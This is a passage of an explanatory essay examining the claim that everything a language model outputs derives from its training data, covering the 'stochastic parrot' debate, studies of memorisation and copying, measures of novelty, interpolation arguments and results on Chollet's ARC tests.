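# The claim that everything a language model outputs derives from its training data

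## The claim and its two readings

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Developers make a model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit an enormous body of text called the training data, much of which they collect from the web. Many people conclude that a language model can only repeat what was in its training data or, a little more carefully, that everything it outputs derives from that data. The claim matters mostly because of what people infer from it, above all that a model cannot reason or create anything.

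The best-known version of the claim comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning", and calls it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means random, but according to definite probabilities). A blunter version appears in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, which paraphrases Bender, a linguist, as saying that these systems "don't reason or create, they put together information based on probability". The essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* says of models that "They simply squawk" and endorses the phrase "stochastic parrot" as an accurate description of how they work.

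"Derives from" has two readings. The strong claim is that a model cannot output anything that goes beyond its training set, whether in wording, ideas or ability. One good counterexample would refute it. The weak claim is that every output depends causally on the training data. This puts no limit on what a model can output, because even when a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, the proof depends causally on that data.

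People who assert the strong claim mean at least three different things by it. The first is that every passage a model outputs already appears somewhere in the training data. This only makes sense for passages of some length, since nearly every single word will appear there. The second, more cautious version is that whole passages may be new, but only as recombinations of pieces found in the data. What this version rules out depends on the size of the pieces, because if single letters count, all English prose is recombination. The third version, which concerns knowledge and ability, is that whatever the wording, the model states no truth that the data did not already contain and solves no problem whose solution was not already there.

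These three grades of the strong claim can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, so a counterexample to one may not refute another. A paraphrase of an encyclopedia entry has new wording but no new knowledge. The word "yes" occurs in the training data millions of times, but it would be new knowledge if it correctly answered a question that nobody had settled and wasn't a lucky guess.

### How a model produces text

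About the simplest possible language model counts which word follows which in its training set. If that set is the three sentences *the cat chased the mouse*, *the dog chased the cat* and *the mouse ate the cheese*, "the" occurs six times, twice before "cat", twice before "mouse" and once each before "dog" and "cheese". After "the", the model therefore gives those words probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. "Cat" comes before "chased" once and ends a sentence once, so each of those continuations gets 1/2. To write a sentence, the model starts with "the", as all three sentences do, and draws each following word at random with these probabilities until it draws the end of a sentence.

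The program can produce *the dog chased the cheese*, which is not in the training set, and it is exactly as likely to do so as to produce *the dog chased the cat*, which is. Only two steps in the new sentence involve chance, "dog" at 1/6 and "cheese" at 1/6, so its probability is 1/36. For the sentence in the training set, the chances are 1/6 for "dog", 1/3 for "cat" and 1/2 for stopping there, which also multiply to 1/36.

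The first grade of the strong claim, that the output contains no new wording, is therefore false even of this toy program. The recombination grade is true of it if the pieces are pairs of neighbouring words, because every such pair in the new sentence occurs in the data. The weak claim is also true, because the program would never write "cheese" without the third sentence in its training set.

Modern models differ from the toy model in two ways that matter here. First, as Bender and colleagues explain, counting models usually looked back five words or fewer, while the Transformer, the network design that replaced them, takes in far longer stretches of text and can stay on topic over paragraphs. Second, a Transformer computes the probabilities from its parameters instead of keeping a table of counts. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters, fitted to 570 gigabytes of text.

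Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets those parameters. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A standard measure of its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is about 1.79 if *p* is 1/6 and about 0.69 if *p* is 1/2. An algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes the changes and moves on to more text.

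The model uses the same parameters in every context, so when the algorithm changes them for one passage, the model's predictions for others also shift. Unlike the toy, which has no entry for a word it never counted, a network returns probabilities for any sequence of tokens in its vocabulary, including sequences nobody has written before. This makes it possible for the network to generalise, meaning to perform correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. Experiments are needed to determine how far it does so.

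After pretraining, developers train the model further on chosen examples, human preferences or rewards, a stage called post-training. A pretrained model continues text of any sort, and post-training shapes it into one that answers questions politely and mostly to the point.

The text a user gives the finished model is called the prompt. The program computes probabilities for the next token, draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws favor the likelier tokens. At temperature 1 the program uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0.5 it squares them and rescales them to sum to one. In the toy model this turns the probabilities after "the" into 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The old sentence about the dog and the cat is then twice as likely as the new one about the cheese, though the training data and the counts are the same. The amount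 of new wording therefore depends partly on the temperature, which is set independently of the training data.

Two lines capture the whole arrangement, and later sections use them:

```
parameters = training(data, architecture, random seed)
output     = sample(parameters, prompt)
```

"Data" here covers post-training as well as pretraining. The architecture is the design of the network, and the random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the parameters' starting values. "Sample" includes the sampling rule, with its temperature and its own random draws.

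The weak claim follows from these lines, since the data help determine the parameters and the parameters help determine the output. The same is true of almost anything that learns, so the weak claim is nearly trivial. The strong claim does not follow, because neither line specifies what kind of procedure training can build into the parameters.

The second line also includes the prompt, which loose versions of the claim tend to leave out. Suppose a chatbot can look up live railway data and reports that a train has left. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio discusses this case in a close reading of the parrot passage, Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*. He argues that the lookup changes little at the level of meaning, since the state of the train reaches the model as more text. That may be right about meaning, but the lookup does change where the information comes from, because the fact came in through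 the prompt and no training text contained it. Bender makes a similar point about older systems in an interview published as Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe AI for Education*. In automatic transcription, a language model helps choose among possible word sequences, but the information ultimately comes from whoever made the sounds. Stated fairly, the strong claim is therefore that a model cannot go beyond its training data and its prompt taken together.

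### What the authors meant by "stochastic parrot"

The phrase comes at the end of a passage about readers. People understand language by forming ideas of what the speaker believes and intends, and they do this with any fluent text, whatever its source. Bender and colleagues argued in their 2021 paper that this habit misleads people when the text comes from a language model, because such text is not based on an intention to communicate, a picture of the world, or a picture of what the reader is thinking. The practical danger they saw was that text would circulate that appeared to come from someone accountable for it, when nobody was.

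On the scale of grades, the definition falls under recombination rather than copying, although the paper also warns that people can extract specific information from a model's training data, including personal details. Later work has measured how much models copy. Eamon Costello, one of the interviewers in the 2025 article, raised the obvious objection that the parrot surely produces something novel all the time. Bender replied that the word "stochastic" accounts for this, because the model is "parroting things back, but not verbatim". Showing that a chatbot's sentence appears nowhere on the web therefore does not refute her claim.

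In the same interview, Bender also clarified that the metaphor is better understood as coming from the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, than from the bird, since actual parrots "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind". She regards the phrase as a description, not an insult, when applied to a language model, but finds it dehumanising when applied to people.

Salvaggio notes that Bender and Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", both published updates on the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026. The title of Mitchell's update denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. The original definition is of "an LM", a language model, so the claim about AI is broader. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people use the term "AI" as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that it does not. If so, "AI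 is a stochastic parrot" has no definite subject. This does not mean Bender has changed her view of chatbots. In *Media*, she lists an Italian op-ed of March 2026, written with Alex Hanna, whose title asks why ChatGPT seems intelligent "without really being so".

Salvaggio attempts a more modest definition: fluent text from systems that have no informed intention and operate without accountability. He adds that the paper's three denials concern what the text is grounded in, not every component of the product around the model. He has the most trouble with the third denial, about the reader's state of mind, because an industry now uses human feedback to fit a model's text to an imagined reader. Training with human feedback is a large part of what has changed since the 2021 definition, which treats language models as string predictors.

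### The slip from the weak claim to the strong one

In conversation, the slip tends to go like this. Someone says that a language model cannot reason because it only gives back its training data. A sceptic points to a problem the model has solved, and the first speaker replies that the solution must have been in the data. When asked where, the speaker concedes that this particular solution may not have been there, but says that the model learned everything it does from the data, so the solution still comes from it. This last statement is the weak claim, and it is true. The speaker then returns to the conclusion that the model cannot reason, as if the weak claim supported it. But that conclusion needs the third grade of the strong claim (no new knowledge or ability), which the speaker has just stopped defending.

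The sentence in WHYY has this kind of gap, because a system could put information together by probability and also reason. For example, a program could actually add numbers and output its results as next-token probabilities, as a language model does. After "7 + 5 =", it would give "12" a probability of 1 and everything else 0. The output format doesn't determine what computation produced the probabilities, so anyone who denies that models reason has to address that computation.

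The sentence is a journalist's summary, and Bender's argument has a further premise. She holds that language pairs form with meaning and that the training data contain only form, so a model trained on them has no access to meaning. This is a substantive argument, and its soundness does not depend on any claim about where outputs come from.

Even so, the 2021 paper at one point infers a limit on the output from a gap in the data. Bender and colleagues write that a model's text cannot have been grounded in communicative intent "because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and add that the machine lacks that ability in any case. Salvaggio raises the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with a listener, and answers that the data preserve the surface of those exchanges but lose the intent underneath. If he is right, one would still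 need a reason to think that whatever is missing from the data must be missing from what training builds, which is the strong claim applied to intent. The remark about the machine's abilities could supply such a reason, but the argument would then rest entirely on that remark.

"So it cannot create" has the same structure, with the added difficulty that a sentence can be new without being creative. *The dog chased the cheese* is new, but hardly anyone would call it a creative achievement. Enthusiasts who show that a model writes sentences nobody has written before therefore refute the no-new-wording version of the claim, but they prove very little about creativity or reasoning.

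A popular retort is that the claim also applies to people. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". The retort works rather well against the weak claim, since what people say also depends on what they have heard and read. It does not address Bender's position, and in the interview she rejected the comparison, arguing that people always experience form and meaning together.

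The two readings also help explain why improvements in the models settle so little. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, divide the critical debate between those who invoke the parrot to dismiss the models and those who treat better performance as a reason to revise the critique. They think both sides misdiagnose the problem, which they take to be in what sense the models work and to whose detriment. But the two sides may be disputing different propositions. Better performance on problems whose solutions were not in the data is evidence against the third grade of the strong claim, but no performance could be evidence against the weak claim.

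## How much output repeats training text

The first grade of the strong claim, that every passage a model outputs already appears in its training data, is false even for a toy program with three training sentences. Real training sets run to trillions of tokens, but even a collection that large comes nowhere near containing most things anyone would want to say.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible strings of 20 tokens, the length of an ordinary sentence. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for its Llama 3 models, contains at most 1.5 × 10¹³ such strings, because at most one starts at each token. Nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ possible strings are gibberish, but if only ten tokens were plausible at each step, there would still be 10²⁰ plausible strings, nearly seven million for every one in the corpus.

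This argument only counts possible strings and doesn't establish which ones a model is likely to output. English has infinitely many possible sentences, but a parrot says only the few it has heard. A model could in principle do the same by putting nearly all its probability on the strings in its training corpus.

### What "cannot output" can mean

Taken literally, the statement that a model cannot output a certain passage is almost always false. The last layer of the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

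```
p(token i) = exp(score i) / (sum of exp(score j) over all tokens j)
```

The exponential of any number is greater than zero, so every token gets some probability. A token whose score is 20 below the top score still gets about 1/485,000,000 of the top token's probability. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also greater than zero.

Some sampling rules make certain strings impossible to generate. Top-*k* sampling, for example, keeps only the *k* most likely tokens at each step (40 is a common choice) and sets the probability of every other token to zero. This limit comes from the sampling rule, and it can also rule out passages that are in the training data.

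So "cannot output" has to mean "is very unlikely to output". But any particular new passage is very unlikely, even if the model almost always writes something new. For example, if a model chose evenly among ten tokens at each step, every 20-token string it could write would have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, yet the string it wrote would almost always be missing from the corpus. The copying claim therefore amounts to saying that the total probability of all passages outside the training data is close to zero. Researchers can estimate this total by letting models write and checking how much of the result appears in the data.

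### Copying in ordinary use

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much chatbots copy when nobody is trying to make them copy. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 ordinary prompts covering 15 kinds of task, such as writing a travel blog post about Rwanda or a tutorial on changing a tyre. The companies do not disclose their training data, so the researchers searched for the output in 10 terabytes of web text from before April 2022. The overlap rate is the share of output characters that fall within a run of at least 50 characters appearing word for word in that text.

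Average overlap rates ran from about 7 percent for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. These are lower bounds, because the models had also trained on text that the researchers did not have. But a match could be as short as 50 characters, or about ten words, and many of the matches are stock phrases. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which a model could produce without copying a particular source. Claude 3 Opus wrote "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which is stronger evidence of copying because it appears on only a handful of web pages.

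Long copies were rare. About 2.5 percent of the outputs contained a copied run of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained a run of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. In the worst cases, nearly the whole response was existing text, often several long snippets from different sources joined together.

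The overlap rate varied widely by task. Encyclopedia entries averaged over 27 percent, while half of the stories that models wrote for prompts from a Reddit fiction forum had no 50-character match. Prompt wording also affected the rate. Telling the Llama 3.1 models not to reproduce existing text cut their rate from around 16 percent to around 6 percent.

People copy much less than models on the same tasks. For stories and explanations posted on Reddit, the median human overlap rate was zero, while the median for models reached 7.5 percent. The exception was film reviews on IMDb, where the human average was over 7 percent. The researchers checked the 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80 percent and found that most were plagiarised, with 101 repeating older IMDb reviews and 21 repeating reviews from other sites.

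Aerni and colleagues asked the models to write news articles about events from before and after their training data ended, to find out how much of the overlap comes from memory and how much from stock journalistic phrases. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Stock phrases therefore seem to account for about half of the overlap in articles about those events, and memory of particular texts for much of the rest.

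All these models date from 2024, and current ones may copy more or less. But even for encyclopedia entries, the task with the most copying, more than 70 percent of the text matched nothing in a 10-terabyte collection of web text. Some of the unmatched text may match training data outside that collection. Ruling this out requires models whose training data researchers can search in full, and tests of such models have had similar results.

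### What models have stored

Overlap rates don't measure memorisation, because a model may have stored a passage that never comes out in ordinary use. Getting a model to produce a passage doesn't show that it memorised the passage, either. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that users can coax a model into outputting almost any string, and that a model can correctly add two numbers without having seen that sum. The legal paper *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) suggests a better criterion, that a model has memorised a training sequence if training led it to give that sequence an unusually high probability.

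Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied a criterion of this sort to 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. For passages throughout each book, they computed the probability that a model would continue with the book's exact next 50 tokens, and counted the passage as memorised if this was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is stricter than it may look, because a model that gave every correct token a 90 percent chance would get 50 in a row only about 0.5 percent of the time.

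They checked the threshold on books published after the models had finished training. In one 2025 novel, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations. A threshold of 0.1 percent therefore carries little risk of counting a lucky guess as memorization.

Most of the models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. It had memorised about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, and the researchers recovered a near-exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from the model. It had also memorised 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4 and 6 percent for similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. No model had memorised more than 0.4 percent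 of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

Averages hide this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used for training. That figure and the result for *1984* can both be right about the same model. The researchers also picked half of the 200 books by hand and included many popular titles, so the books are not a random sample.

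Popularity matters because popular text appears on the web many times. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, had already found that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the data and when the prompt taken from it is longer. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages that seldom reproduced the second half of a training document when given the first half. One of the few documents flagged was an Estonian medical text that appeared in the data five times, not counting translations.

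Tests that require an exact match also miss slightly altered copies. In an example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), an early Llama model continues a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly as the book does 14 percent of the time. Including two slightly different versions of the continuation brings the total to 36 percent. For OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, allowing small differences raised the share of memorised Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. More than 97 percent of the passages were still not memorised by this test.

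Better tests may find more repeated training text, but only up to a limit, because a model's parameters can hold only so much. Morris and colleagues estimated this limit by training small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 equally likely tokens carries 11 bits of information, since 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a string of 64 such tokens carries 704 bits. The researchers compared this amount with how well a trained model predicted the strings to calculate how many bits it had stored. As they added more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

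At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens. Suppose that a model with a general knowledge of the language needs only one more bit per token to record a text's exact wording, which is probably an underestimate. The model could then hold about 0.2 percent of its corpus word for word, if it stored nothing else. A model with 70 billion parameters could hold less than 2 percent. This extrapolation is rough, since the largest models in the random-string experiment had about 20 million parameters, but the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 500 times the estimated capacity to hold its whole corpus.

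On the same assumption, a novel of 100,000 tokens takes up the capacity of about 28,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of a model with 70 billion. A model can therefore contain all of *1984* even though it stores hardly any of its training data overall.

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text, after carefully removing duplicates. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they stored less about individual passages and began to do better on unseen text. On the largest datasets, they completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so the remaining word-for-word completions occurred because the text was predictable. The training data of commercial models is never this free of duplicates, and repeated text is probably the source of many of the long copies people find.

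### Measures of novelty

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) introduced RAVEN, an early set of tests for measuring novelty in model output, in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* They used models whose training data was available: three small models trained on Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which was trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued 1,000 texts. The researchers then checked every *n*-gram, or run of *n* words, in the continuations against the training data and the preceding text, and did the same for the original human-written continuations.

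Most runs of five or more words in the models' output were new, meaning they did not appear in the training text, and almost all runs longer than six words were. Short runs were new less often in the models' text than in human text. In the Wikipedia experiments, 6 percent of the word pairs in the human text were new, compared with only 2 to 3 percent in the models' text. GPT-2 also made up words, including "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness", but it sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. The claim that models only output copies is therefore false, but it is not safe to assume that a given passage is original.

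Studies disagree on whether models write more novel text than people do. McCoy and colleagues found that long runs of words were more novel in model text than in human text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) studied a different family of models, Pythia, and found the opposite for runs of more than four words. Larger models wrote less novel text than smaller ones, and stricter sampling rules also reduced novelty. Writing fewer new phrases than people do is still far from writing none, so these results don't support the claim that models only copy.

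Counting *n*-grams can miss copied text when some of the words have been changed. If a student replaces every fifth word of an encyclopedia entry with a synonym, the result may share no run of five words with the original and would count as new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, tried to measure novelty of content instead. They converted each text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together for texts with similar meanings. They then searched the complete pretraining data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, for the passages closest to each output.

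Any English text will be somewhat similar to something in a corpus that large, so a raw similarity score means little. The researchers therefore divided each score by the median score for human writing from outside the corpus. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as such writing typically is, and a higher number means it is closer.

SmolLM scored about 1 when it continued a human text, and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Both scored higher still when they wrote from an empty prompt, which makes sense because they had only their training to draw on. Correct solutions to school maths problems were also similar to the training data, probably because there are a limited number of ways to write one. Post-training on instructions generally made the output less similar to the pretraining data.

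One example suggests that part of the extra novelty after post-training may be error. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the pretrained SmolLM2 answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88. The post-trained version warned that gum can block the digestive system and scored 0.51. The benchmark counted both answers as correct, but its reference answer is that the gum will pass through. The study is also limited by model size, since its largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. And the distance between embeddings cannot show whether new wording expresses new ideas, which the next section discusses.

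Novelty is also a poor guide to quality. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues hired 26 professional writers to rate individual expressions in fiction by people and by models. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it original and thought it made sense both by itself and in context. Among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual *n*-grams, about 91 percent of ratings were not "creative". In one such expression, OpenAI's GPT-5 described someone saying the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The writers admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a person wrote using very common word sequences.

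The writers judged only about 7 percent of all expressions original, so the 91 percent is weaker evidence than it appears. An increase of one standard deviation in how unusual the wording was roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. But in the open models' text, unlike in the human texts, more unusual wording also made an expression less likely to fit its context. A model can therefore raise its novelty score by writing nonsense. McCoy and colleagues had already found that every change to the sampling rule that made the text more novel also made it worse.

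### When is a passage "in the data"?

Counts of copied text assume that a passage either is or is not in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected about 150,000 passages, each 50 tokens long, that it could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40 percent of the deleted passages word for word.

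The researchers randomly picked some of the passages that models could still complete after deletion, searched the original data for similar text, and found a near-duplicate of every one. Deleting the exact passage had left these other versions in place. They then tried a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages. About 1 percent of the completions remained, and many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, that a model can continue without having seen that particular stretch. The researchers saw no sign that any model had creatively reinvented a deleted text.

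The researchers also taught models to produce a passage without ever showing it to them intact. One such passage was a post about tokens by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. They made many copies of it and replaced different parts of each with random tokens, so that no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. In one version, about half of the tokens in each copy were random. After a little training on such copies, even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced the original word for word. A search of the training data for matching passages would have found nothing, although the copies together contained the whole text.

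Whether a passage is "in the data" depends on how much of it has to match. If all 50 tokens have to match exactly, the retrained models came up with thousands of famous quotations and other passages by themselves, which is absurd. If five tokens in a row are enough, almost any paragraph of ordinary English is in the data, even one nobody has written before. RAVEN showed that the copying claim is false under the strict criterion. The claim is nearly true under the loose criterion, but only because it then means that models recombine small pieces.

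When a model completes a long, distinctive passage word for word, its training data almost certainly contained something very like that passage, but not necessarily the copy that an author or publisher has in mind. A search that finds no match does not prove that the model composed the text. Finding out which training texts made an output more likely requires other methods, such as the influence functions described in a later section.

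Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by degree, rather than asking whether a passage is in the training data. They calculate how many bits shorter a description of the passage becomes when the trained model is available, then subtract the reduction that a good general model of the same kind of text would give. Their example is a training text containing a request for 2¹⁰⁰ and the 31-digit answer. If the general model can do the arithmetic, it can predict the digits without having stored them, so they don't count as memorised. The result depends on which general model is used for comparison.

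### Copyright

Copyright law mostly concerns particular works. To infringe, an output generally has to be substantially similar to protected expression in a specific book or article, and it is not enough that the book was in the training data and slightly affected the parameters. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, and the US court decided for Meta. According to Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, the court noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. Whether companies may copy books to train on them is a separate issue, which the court treated under the American doctrine of fair use. Measurements by Cooper and colleagues suggest that the owners of *Harry Potter* would have much better evidence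 of copying than Kadrey has for *Sandman Slim*, even though both books were in the same training collection. The researchers therefore argue that class actions, which need all the authors to have essentially the same complaint, are a poor fit for claims about memorisation.

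## Interpolation and recombination of training examples

In the second grade of the strong claim, a model can write new passages, but only by blending or rearranging pieces of its training examples. Almost any text fits that description if the pieces are small enough, so people who make this claim usually mean something stricter. They say, in terms taken from mathematics, that models interpolate (fill in between known cases) but cannot extrapolate (go beyond them).

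### The convex hull

If it was 10 degrees at noon and 14 at two o'clock, a guess of 12 for one o'clock is interpolation and a guess for midnight is extrapolation. For data with more than one dimension, the usual definition relies on the convex hull. Each training example becomes a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The convex hull of the examples x₁ to xₙ contains every weighted average of them:

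```
w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ,   where each w ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + ... + wₙ = 1
```

The convex hull of a set of pins in a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and a point outside it counts as extrapolation.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. A point in the hull has to lie within the range of the data on every dimension. As a rough illustration, suppose there are 1,000 examples with 3,000 independent measurements each. A new example has only a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a record high or low on any one measurement, but its chance of setting no records at all is about 1 in 400. Being in the hull is a stricter condition still,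 because the point must also lie within the range of the data in every other direction.

The paper also cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if the number of examples is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if it is below. For 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion examples, and adding two dimensions nearly doubles it.

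Real images gave similar results. A trained image network turned each picture into 512 numbers, and the experiment used a random selection of these. With 10 of the numbers, at least 90 percent of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, only 14 percent of handwritten digits and at most 1 percent of photographs did.

On this definition, the claim that models only interpolate is false, but even an unremarkable new photograph of a cat counts as extrapolation. Under one standard encoding of text, so does every new string, even if it differs from an old one by a single comma. This encoding represents a string as a row of zeros and ones, with a one marking which token stands at each position. Any average of different strings contains fractions, so no new string can be in the hull of the old ones. Interpolation in this space is therefore exact copying, which makes the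 claim equivalent to the first grade.

### Why the space matters

Two training points lie on a circle of radius 1, at 0 and 90 degrees, and a new point lies at 45 degrees. If each point is described by its angle, the new point is exactly halfway between the training points. If each is described by its horizontal and vertical position, the training points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their weighted averages all lie on the straight line between them, and the new point, at about (0.71, 0.71), is off that line. Whether the new point counts as interpolation or extrapolation therefore depends on which description is used.

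In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) uses an example of this kind against Balestriero and colleagues. He trained image classifiers whose last hidden layer had 128 numbers, then trained a second network to compress those 128 into fewer and reconstruct them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in these small spaces nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

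Balestriero and colleagues' answer to this sort of result is that compression can make extrapolation look like interpolation. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which is in the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. The resulting pictures no longer showed which points were outside the hull. The two papers' results don't contradict each other, because they concern different spaces, and there is no special reason to call either one the real space.

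The forum essay *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* says that whether language models can be creative depends on whether new works lie inside the hull. It also observes that a model learns its own embeddings, so different training could move a point from outside the hull to inside it. The second point seriously weakens the first. The claim that a model "only interpolates" is meaningless until someone specifies a space, and they have to do so before seeing the output, because afterwards they can nearly always find a description that places the output between the examples.

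When Bonnasse-Gahot kept 16 numbers per image, about half the test images were outside the convex hull of the training data, but being outside it was a poor guide to which images the network got wrong. Distance to the nearest training example was a better guide, whether the image was inside or outside the hull. He used small image networks, but one can test on any model whether performance declines, as it did in his, when inputs become less like the training data.

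### Chollet's version

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and the ARC series of reasoning tests, has developed this claim furthest. In the *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he calls deep learning models "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets" and says this explains both their power and their difficulty with novelty. Willison (2024) quotes him saying that language models "work via memorization and interpolation".

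Chollet thinks that a language model stores an enormous number of templates, meaning reusable procedures for kinds of task, and retrieves and blends them. This is the strongest form of the view, and it doesn't depend on any convex hull. He compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI*. A model that blends templates and one that works out new procedures could both score highly on familiar kinds of task, so telling them apart requires tasks that are easy for people and unlike anything in the training data. If a model fails these tasks but passes much harder exams, its abilities probably don't extend beyond its templates.

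Chollet designed ARC for this purpose, with puzzles that need only the kind of knowledge a small child has, and for years the results supported him. OpenAI's models scored 0 percent on the first version in 2020 and 5 percent in 2024. That year he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80 percent within a year. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times the computing power. Chollet said o3 could adapt to novel tasks in a way that earlier GPT models never had. On the second version of ARC, which tests whether a system can combine learned concepts in new ways, o3 scored only 1 or 2 percent.

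The third version consists of games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified scores as 0.51 percent at the launch in March 2026 and 7.78 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

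Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet responded that progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, declined to call Astra AGI, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Chollet can change his forecast without giving up his account of how the models work. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he denied that language models could adapt to novelty, but made an exception for those that do "active inference" or run inside a search loop. A model that acts, observes and revises its picture of a game arguably falls under this exception. That leaves his view covering only a model that answers in one go from stored patterns.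 The prediction that systems built on language models will fail at unfamiliar tasks has held up badly.

Astra probably did recombine concepts it already had, such as objects and obstacles, but so do the people who solve these games. A later section covers tests that alter familiar problems to see whether a model can still solve them.

### Sums modulo 113

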